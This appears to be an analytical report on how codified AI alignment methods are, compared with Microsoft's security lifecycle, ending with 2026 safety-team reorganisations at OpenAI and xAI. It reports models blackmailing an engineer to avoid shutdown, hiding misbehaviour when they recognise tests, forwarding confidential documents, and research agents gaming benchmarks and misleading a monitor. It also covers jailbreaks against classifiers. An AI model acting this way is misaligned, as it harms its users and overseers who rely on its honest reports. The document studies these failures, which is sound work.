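Some of the gain also had little to do with better programming. Windows Server 2003 shipped with many features switched off, and the Final Security Review significantly influenced those settings. Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the web server in the product's first two years, and the flaw was in a component that customers had to install separately. Customers were safer as a result, but the central team deserves part of the credit, so the bulletin counts can't measure what product teams achieved by themselves.

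The timing weakens the claim that codification made absorption work. All three products in the table went through security pushes in 2002, and Microsoft released them before the SDL became mandatory. The best-known evidence for the SDL therefore comes from its rough early form. Crude methods can evidently help when almost everyone stops other work to apply them, but 8,500 people working for two months is about 1,400 person-years of labour. A company can do that in an emergency, but it needs a less labour-intensive method for every release, which is a reason to codify even if the uncodified version works.

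Later evidence is mixed. Lipner cited a fuzz test by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, that found almost a hundred bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. This is a better comparison than bulletin counts because it doesn't depend on what Microsoft chose to announce. However, Microsoft had meanwhile been fuzzing its own products, so a fuzz test may show more improvement than other tests would.

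Critics judged the 2002 halt by what users experienced. *Musings* (;login:, 2020) concluded "It didn't work", because people still had to install patches constantly. James Forshaw, who has spent his career finding flaws in Windows, disagreed in the 2022 collection. He thought exploitable bugs had definitely become harder to find, but there were now more places to look. Both could be right, because the number of flaws users must patch depends on both how much software there is and how carefully developers write it.

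### An error rate that attackers can change

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) never had an equivalent to the known false-alarm rate of a control chart. Lipner and Howard wrote that reliable measures of a program's security are very hard to devise, so Microsoft tracked substitutes such as how many engineers had taken the training. In their team's opinion, threat modelling was the most valuable step. Bug counts are a poor measure of its value, because the bugs it prevents are never counted.

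An error rate can also become out of date when attackers invent new methods. Howard gives the example of Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's browser-based email program. In October 2003 Microsoft fixed a flaw in it that let attackers insert their own code into a page. The following March an outside company described a new, related attack, and within months the program needed another fix. Reviewers in October could have followed every instruction and still missed the second flaw. This is why Microsoft made its engineers repeat their security training every year.

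Microsoft's product teams took over a method that was only partly codified by the strict definition of codified practice. It was written down, and trained non-specialists could apply most of it. It had tests for particular steps, but no known error rate for the whole method. Requiring alignment methods to have a known error rate before product teams take them over would set a higher standard than Microsoft's method met in 2004.

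### What the product teams never took over

Microsoft kept a central security team, and Lipner and Howard call such a team critical to making the SDL work. The central team wrote and revised the process, trained the engineers and investigated vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. It also carried out the Final Security Review, so that someone outside the product team judged whether the software was ready.

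Each product team had an adviser from the central team, known as a "security buddy", from the start of the project until release. Advisers helped developers solve problems but did not solve them on the developers' behalf. Microsoft kept the central team small compared with its engineering staff so that responsibility for secure software stayed with the people who wrote it. Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, attributes much of the SDL's success to this emphasis on helping developers rather than measuring their compliance. He thinks it also helped that developers accepted that security mattered.

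The central team could turn one product's failure into a rule for all the others. In 2007 attackers found a flaw in how Windows Vista handled animated cursors, although Vista had gone through the SDL. eWeek's *Microsoft to Fix Development with Lessons Learned from ANI* reports that the security team published an account of why its process had missed the bug, and considered banning at least one risky function that remained in code written before the SDL. A product team would have had less reason to do this for other teams.

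The ability to change everyone's work also meant that a mistake could waste a lot of labour. When Infosecurity Magazine asked Lipner what advice he would give his successor, he said to insist rigorously that each step in the SDL be effective. Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles. If a new step takes each of them one day a year, it uses at least 30,000 working days annually, or well over a century of labour, whether or not it finds anything.

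The team therefore became more selective about new steps. Howard reports that anyone who proposed an improvement to the SDL also had to propose a way to automate it. This kept the process manageable but favoured methods that could be automated. By March 2005 Microsoft had not dropped any existing steps, though the process was less than a year old. Howard later said that his colleagues would cut any part that proved useless.

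### Later failures and safer languages

The SDL began when Microsoft mostly sold software that customers installed and ran themselves. Microsoft now runs much of its software as an online service, so it also has to protect the keys, accounts and machines behind that service. Its engineers adapted the SDL to online services and to faster release schedules with no final phase. They sorted the requirements into those a team must meet in every short cycle of work, those it must meet only once, and those it must meet in rotation.

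Microsoft still had a serious security failure in 2023, when hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens for mailboxes and read the email of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Part of the problem was an old key that the company should have retired, which is a failure in running a service more than in writing code. The case shows that a company can write the best-known security manual in its industry and later neglect security, though it doesn't show that a large central department would have protected the key better.

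Microsoft responded to the intrusion with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme. Howard presented it as an extension of the SDL in a 2026 keynote looking back over nearly 25 years of the process. According to daily.dev, he warned about attacks on accounts and access tokens. He also said that AI agents had cut the time to resolve security problems from 5.9 months to 1.6, though he wants people to keep checking, because language models can write code with subtle flaws.

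His most urgent advice was about programming languages. In C and C++, programmers have to check that data fits in the memory set aside for it, and much of the training in 2002 taught them to do this more carefully. A memory-safe language such as Rust does the check for them, so most buffer overruns are either caught by the compiler or stop the program before an attacker can use them.

Microsoft knew the principle by September 2002, when Lipner told Stevenson that programmers could not write a buffer overrun in code managed by .NET. Yet 24 years later Howard was still urging developers to move away from C and C++. The SDL is not necessarily to blame, since Windows contains an enormous amount of old code that would be slow and risky to rewrite, and early .NET was poorly suited to the core of an operating system.

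Google made faster progress with Android by concentrating on new code. Its developers wrote more of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google reported in late 2025 that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019.

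## How much of alignment work is codified?

Google could report a fall in Android's memory errors because engineers agree on what a memory error is and can count them. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field has anything comparable. Some call it preparadigmatic, and others think Kuhn's framework is the wrong way to understand it.

### The dispute over the label

The label "preparadigmatic" fits best in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, this is why Dovetail describes many of its research problems as a search for definitions. Researchers who are still trying to define what a goal is can't yet measure how often an AI system has the wrong one.

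Other alignment researchers do have measurements, but critics say these measure the wrong problem. The critics distinguish aligning a product from aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A coding assistant is aligned as a product if it usually does what the programmer wants and the company can correct it when it doesn't. For a superintelligence, the critics want good reason to expect safe behaviour to persist when the system helps build its successor, and that successor builds another. They also expect ordinary experiments to stop working, because the system might understand the experiment better than the experimenter does. On this view, a falling rate of bad answers from chatbots is progress on aligning products but not on aligning a superintelligence.

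Some of their opponents think this asks too much of the model. Governments monitor nuclear material rather than relying on every physicist to refuse to build a bomb, and they could monitor AI development too. Others see no evidence that current methods will fail on more capable systems. The critics answer that there is no evidence the methods will work either, and that the companies building the systems should bear the burden of proof.

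A different objection is that Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences of discovery, in which rival schools of physicists could disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to build a capable, safe AI system, and they disagree more about how to build it than about the goal, though the competing definitions of alignment show that they don't fully agree on the goal either. Supporters of this objection instead compare alignment to a complex engineering project such as the Apollo programme. Much engineering advances through small improvements that different people make independently and then combine. In machine learning, for instance, one team can clean the training data while another speeds up the training algorithm.

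Defenders of the label reply that small improvements add up only after someone has solved the central problem. Engineers designing a new surgical robot, for example, first have to find out which instruments it must hold and how far its arm must reach. Better gearboxes are progress only once these requirements are settled, because even an excellent gearbox won't save a design that gets them wrong. The two sides disagree about which stage alignment has reached, and people in a field can be slow to notice that its central problem has been solved.

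*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to quantify the comparison with engineering by estimating person-years of effort. It concludes that alignment is harder than developing the steam engine was but probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Such a percentage depends on knowing roughly how much work there is in total, and those who defend calling the field "preparadigmatic" say nobody knows that.

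*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* rejects the idea that alignment can be finished. It compares alignment to a marriage or an economy, which people have to keep adjusting because everyone involved changes. That may be right, but the work might still be codifiable. Aircraft maintenance never ends either, and airlines follow very detailed manuals for it.

### How solved do researchers think it is?

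Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He uses a diagram by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through the steam engine and Apollo, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If the only work left is to train away faults that people can easily detect, Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine and doesn't expect to fail.

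But he thinks researchers haven't yet met the problems that would make it hard. People can still read what a model did and judge it. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch because their bad reasoning was in plain view. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such training rewards a model for acquiring money and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and companies had since done too little of this training to test his fear.

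Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had been nervous in early 2025, when several models cheated on programming tests or lied a lot. By the end of the year, Anthropic had found that simple changes to training removed much of this behavior. He still described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can understand what the models produce.

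In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task) remain unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic and quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, said that basic methods of supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much would break down once models were far beyond human ability.

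Apart from Garriga-Alonso, these people mostly disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. They agree that researchers can find and fix many faults in current models, and that nobody has shown how to supervise a model whose work people can't follow. A single label for the whole field hides the difference between those faults and the unsolved problem of supervision, and a company deciding what to move needs to know about particular methods.

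### Four tests for a method

To judge how codified an alignment method is, it helps to ask four things:

- Do the people who use it agree on which failure it should prevent and how to measure that failure?
- Can a trained engineer who had no part in inventing it apply it from written instructions?
- Does anyone know how often it misses a failure or raises a false alarm?
- Is there evidence that it works on the next, more capable model?

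AI companies need the last test because they replace their models every few months, and a method that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Factories didn't need it because products like bolts don't become more intelligent from one year to the next.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that 99.9% success might be excellent in most of AI, but that in alignment even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. Showing that a failure rate is this low takes many tests. A model that fails in 0.1% of cases has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests, which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. The tests also have to resemble the situations where failure matters.

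A method with a high error rate can still be useful if the rate is known, as with the control chart. Microsoft's product teams took over security without knowing the error rates of their methods.

### Training on a written specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These documents describe how a model should behave, including when instructions conflict. For example, a shop may tell its chatbot to discuss only its products, and a customer may then describe a medical emergency.

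A company can train a model in three stages to follow such a document. The model first learns from texts that describe the character it should have. It then imitates sample conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training strengthens whatever scores highly under the document's rules.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested the results from outside the companies. Its researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and tries to lead the tested model into misbehaving over several turns. They also searched for simpler failures that show up in a single answer, checked each suspicious transcript against the company's document, and compared their findings with what the company had published. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude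 Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The severity of the worst violation by a GPT model fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale.

That is strong evidence of improvement, but outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused it. The rates also depend on the audit method. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers by writing prompts for individual statements in a specification and asking another model to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, each judged by its own company's model. The Petri audit deliberately searched for problems. Neither method measures how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation.

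OpenAI has since released its own set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Alan Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that every developer should report how far its models adhere to their specification. If developers reported this using a common method, the field would be closer to having a standard error rate.

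It is less clear whether the training has the same effect everywhere. Anthropic ran further reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, each trained on different starting data. The versions that began better aligned remained better aligned than the others. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in stages like those above, reported mixed results. Lying on factual questions fell after the first two stages, then returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning based on the constitution. In one test, two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model had declined to do when given the same prompt. None of the models blackmailed anyone, and the training caused no egregious misalignment in a separate test.

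These models were smaller than the ones companies sell, and the training may work better on larger ones. Anthropic's staff may also know how to do it well in ways they haven't written down. Either way, an engineer who followed the published outline couldn't count on getting Anthropic's results.

### Misuse classifiers and probes

A misuse classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and blocks it if someone seems to be seeking dangerous help. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers begin with a written list of what to allow and block. The list allows ordinary chemistry, for example, but not instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model turns the list into many sample requests and answers, including translated and disguised ones, and engineers train the classifiers on these samples. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as it appears,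 so it can stop the model halfway through.

Anthropic published error rates for the system in early 2025. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Attackers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier, stricter version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the newer version for a week, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

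Activation probes do a similar job with less computation because they reuse activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, where the harmful part may be a few lines among many pages. Its researchers designed probes that handled long texts better, and found that they could get good accuracy with little computation by using a language model to check only the cases where the probe was unsure. Google has used what it learned to put probes into its Gemini products. Anthropic's newer classifiers also use a probe for a first check, and the company reports that they refuse only about 0.05% of real traffic.

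Of the alignment methods considered here, this comes closest to a control chart. The company decides what counts as a failure, the procedure is written down, and real traffic gives a reliable rate of false alarms. The rate of misses is less reliable because it covers only known attacks, which was also the problem with Outlook Web Access. If the company changes models, it can probably keep a classifier that reads text, but it has to retrain a probe because the new model will have different activations.

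Classifiers are also the method that has the least to do with alignment. They stop people from misusing a model but don't change what the model tends to do. For example, a classifier that blocked all help with nerve agents wouldn't stop a coding assistant from deleting failing tests.

### Behavioural tests, and models that recognize them

Companies test a model for misalignment by placing it in situations where it could misbehave. In one well-known test, a model working for a fictional company learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him to prevent this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training, and that blackmail was one of several problems it found. Anthropic's shorter account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude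 Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

The improvement doesn't just reflect practice on blackmail scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic wrote training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, but eventually settled on data quite unlike the test. In that data, a user, rather than the AI, can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

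Automated audits test more situations than a fixed scenario does. In the version Leike describes, an auditing agent receives something to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. Another model then scores the transcript. Leike calls this the best measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. On this measure, Claude models improved clearly between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

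The scores are better for comparing models than as error rates. Anthropic warns that the frequency estimates from its own audits are rough, because the auditors were searching for interesting failures and often adjusted a scenario's details to suit a particular model. Another model might seem safer only because nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be 1% (20% of 5%). If its successor recognizes 96% of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.2%, even though the successor behaves no better in real use.

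Anthropic has some evidence that its models' awareness of being tested explains little of its progress. While developing Opus 4.5, its researchers found and removed a dataset that was making the model much more aware of tests. They also examined the model's internal workings to estimate how much this awareness affected its behaviour. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, reducing it should have made the scores worse, but the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but a fairly minor one compared with the improvement. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

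His conclusion is reasonable for Opus 4.5, although the company was assessing its own product and had changed other things during development. It may not hold for later models. Hubinger thinks models are getting better at telling when they are being tested and expects some to become better at hiding misalignment. An engineer can run a behavioural test from instructions and report the score, but it still takes a researcher to work out whether the model recognized the test and what difference that made.

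### Finding hidden goals

Watching a model's behaviour may never reveal a goal it is hiding. Researchers practise finding hidden goals in models where they have planted one. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Hubinger explains that the model also picked up behaviour it had only read about. It had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model as well as a set of tricks. Four teams who didn't know this aim then investigated the model. Three found the aim, using methods that included searching the training data and looking inside the network. The fourth team could only talk to the model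 and did not find it.

Three successes out of four is promising, but four teams are too few to give a usable error rate. Even if the teams had worked under identical conditions, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The teams were also experts who chose their own methods, so the exercise doesn't show that a trained engineer could do the job from a manual.

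The biggest difficulty is that the exercise had a correct answer because somebody planted the hidden goal. In a real model, nobody knows whether there is one to find, so a clean result would prove as little as a clean fuzz test. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might also look different from a planted one.

Hubinger still favours this research, and he thinks looking inside the network could eventually give researchers a method that more capable models can't easily defeat. A more capable model may get better at appearing aligned in a test, but it won't necessarily get better at doing so without thinking about the deception.

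### Supervising a more capable system

People will struggle to train a system to give good answers if they can't tell which answers are good. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as the problem of aligning models smarter than people.

Nobody can yet run the real experiment, so researchers use a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and a stronger model as the system to be supervised. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but it saw only the teacher's unreliable labels. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

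(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right and a student with correct labels would get 80%, then a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. Within five days the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's score from 64.6% to 79.4%.

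The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, though another promising method failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the leading ideas on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, so the idea has not yet been shown to work on that model. They suspect they were getting too little information out of the model and that a better attempt might succeed.

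The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. The researchers could catch this because they knew what a real solution would involve.

The measure needs correct labels for comparison. The experimenters have them because people can judge chatbot answers, but they wouldn't have them for work that no person can judge. Leike says his team made little progress during 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work with no clear right answer, even though it had focused its scalable oversight research on them. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct labels don't benefit much from careful reasoning, so its techniques have little to improve.

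### The verdicts

| Kind of work | Agreed failure | Written procedure | Known error rate | Next model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a specification | Yes, within each company | Yes, but results vary between models | Several, depending on the audit | Fewer violations in newer models | Partly codified |
| Misuse classifiers and probes | Yes | Yes | Yes for false alarms, but misses only for known attacks | Probably for classifiers, but probes need retraining | Mostly codified |
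| Behavioural tests | Yes, for named behaviours | Yes | No, partly because models may recognize tests | Uncertain | Procedure codified, interpretation not |
| Finding hidden goals | Only where researchers planted the goal | No | No | Unknown | Open research |
| Supervising more capable systems | Only where correct answers exist | No | No | One idea showed no clear gain at production scale | Open research |

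The claim that most alignment work is uncodified is therefore too broad. Companies already apply specification training, classifiers and behavioural tests to the models they sell, and these methods are about as codified as Microsoft's security process was when product teams took it over. If "most" means most of the alignment work a company does on each model before release, the claim is probably false.

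It holds up much better for systems too capable for people to check. Work on hidden goals and on supervising stronger systems matters most for these systems, and neither has a written procedure. Progress on the codified methods doesn't necessarily advance either one.

### Can AI agents do the work already?

If an AI agent can apply a method after reading the published research, the method might not need a specialist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could do this for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. The August study covered more failures and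 compared the agents with human researchers.

For each failure, the study gave five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a survey of earlier research and three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

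The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts out giving safe answers 60% of the time and reaches 90%, the method scores 75%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that scores 80% on two benchmarks and zero on a third gets zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This stopped the agents from succeeding on some benchmarks by neglecting others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

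The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains remained when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better than the originals in most of the Petri audits. When the agents worked from one benchmark instead of several, their results did not carry over.

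The comparison with people is less conclusive. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea, and received ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat it as a direct comparison. The study does show how cheap automated search has become. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers used for training, and one person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

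Several details suggest that fixing such failures is becoming routine. The agents mostly used well-known techniques. Against sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier research. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. In a single trial on sycophancy without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. One trial isn't much evidence, but the result fits the idea that much of the necessary knowledge is already in print.

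In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples. However, the agent was optimizing for this score, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with much more than ten failures. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

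All of this depended on people having named the failures and built ways to measure them. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, although the version on Anthropic's blog had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each attempt at a fix would take far longer than half an hour of training. The researchers also didn't check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the return of lying in gpt-oss-20b gives reason to do.

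The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the reported winning methods came from a cheating attempt, but the researchers warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

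Benchmarks limit the damage from such behaviour because fixes are tested against them rather than judged by opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on fuzzy tasks, which have no such check, could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and that developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage anything. One reason, according to a commenter on Leike's essay, is that human research groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, whereas copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

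Leike is less worried. He expects that experts could follow the work of an automated researcher about as capable as a person, because alignment research is their own field. Barak agrees that AI can help, but he doesn't think current models are aligned well enough to take over the research, or that a single clever idea is all that's missing.

The August study therefore supports absorbing one part of alignment work. Once researchers have defined a failure and built several good benchmarks for it, a product team could probably use agents like these to reduce it. Specialists still have to decide which failures to look for and whether a benchmark really measures them, and they may soon have more of this work to do. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

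## Why have AI companies moved safety teams into model development?

Specialists who design evaluations learn most from the newest models, which are usually still in development. In 2026 OpenAI moved many of its safety specialists closer to the researchers who build those models. Around the same time, former employees of Elon Musk's xAI said it had all but abandoned safety work, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. AI companies use "safety" more broadly than "alignment", so a safety team may also try to stop criminals from misusing a model or test whether it could help someone make a weapon.

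### OpenAI's three changes

In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That purpose is much wider than making models do what people intend, so the closure is weaker evidence about alignment research than the team's name suggests.

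The July change went further, putting all of OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Heidecke's work had included tests for dangerous capabilities as well as alignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Since Glaese already led alignment, the main effect was to put the rest of OpenAI's safety work under the same research executive.

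In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

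### "Everyone's job" at xAI

In February, two of xAI's co-founders announced within about a day of each other that they were leaving. One, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counts six departures among the company's twelve founders. Musk said some people had to go because he was reorganizing the company to work faster.

Former xAI employees gave The Verge a different explanation. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one who called safety a "dead org" at the company. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee also alleged that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, less restricted.

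Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the world's safest cars and rockets without huge independent safety departments.

This argument repeats the quality control precedent, and it has some merit. Japanese manufacturers did make quality part of everyone's job, but they trained workers first and usually kept specialist audits. Carmakers and rocket companies also answer to government regulators, and a rocket explosion is an obvious failure. Even if Musk is right about Tesla and SpaceX, the comparison supports xAI's approach only if its engineers have similarly reliable methods and somebody checks that they use them.

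The former employees spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but Grok's record fits their account. It generated posts praising Hitler in the summer of 2025, and late that year people used it to flood X with sexualized images of others without their consent. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. If these accounts are accurate, xAI stopped doing much of its safety work rather than absorbing it into its engineering teams.

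### What kind of moves were these?

A company can move a finished safety technique into model development, move the specialists who invent such techniques, or remove independent review. The 2026 changes mostly moved people and changed reporting lines.

| Change | Finished technique transferred? | Specialists transferred? | Independent review removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | None reported | Yes, to other teams | Probably not, given the team's purpose |
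| OpenAI's safety teams under Glaese | None reported | Yes, to research leadership | Weakened, because the reviewers now report to a research executive |
| OpenAI's Preparedness work | None reported | Yes, to separate subject leads | Disputed |
| xAI | None reported | Unclear | Yes, if the former employees are right |

None of OpenAI's changes quite matches Microsoft's decision to make product teams responsible for security. Glaese runs research, not a product. A research executive has more reason than a product manager to protect work that won't produce results for years, but is also responsible for how quickly the next model improves. OpenAI's changes are therefore only a partial test of what would happen if product teams took over alignment.

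### The case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Wired that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. An earlier role could matter because researchers choose a model's training tasks and rewards long before anyone sets a launch date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that a safety team that arrives at the end can still find problems, but by then many of the decisions that led to them are final.

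If a model learns during training to pass difficult tasks by searching for hidden answer files, a researcher who notices in the first week can repair the tasks or change the reward. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can delay the launch, add a filter or ask for more training, but these options cost the company more and may not remove the behavior.

Another reason, Chen wrote in his memo to staff, was that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. A four-week review uses about 15% of the cycle if a company releases a model every 26 weeks, but half of it if the company releases one every eight weeks. Combining the teams lets reviewers start during training. But shorter release cycles also give executives a reason to shorten the review, which adds to the worry about integration.

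Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described the Preparedness change as a deeper integration of safety with model development, and said the company's technical advances required more robust safeguards, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A separate team can also end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. The cyber specialists have a better chance of getting a flaw fixed the same week if they sit with the engineers who build the systems.

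Working closely with model developers also lets safety researchers use unreleased models and find out sooner whether a fix worked. Neither strictly requires the two groups to share a boss. A company could give a separate safety team the same access, though a team that has to request access may wait longer.

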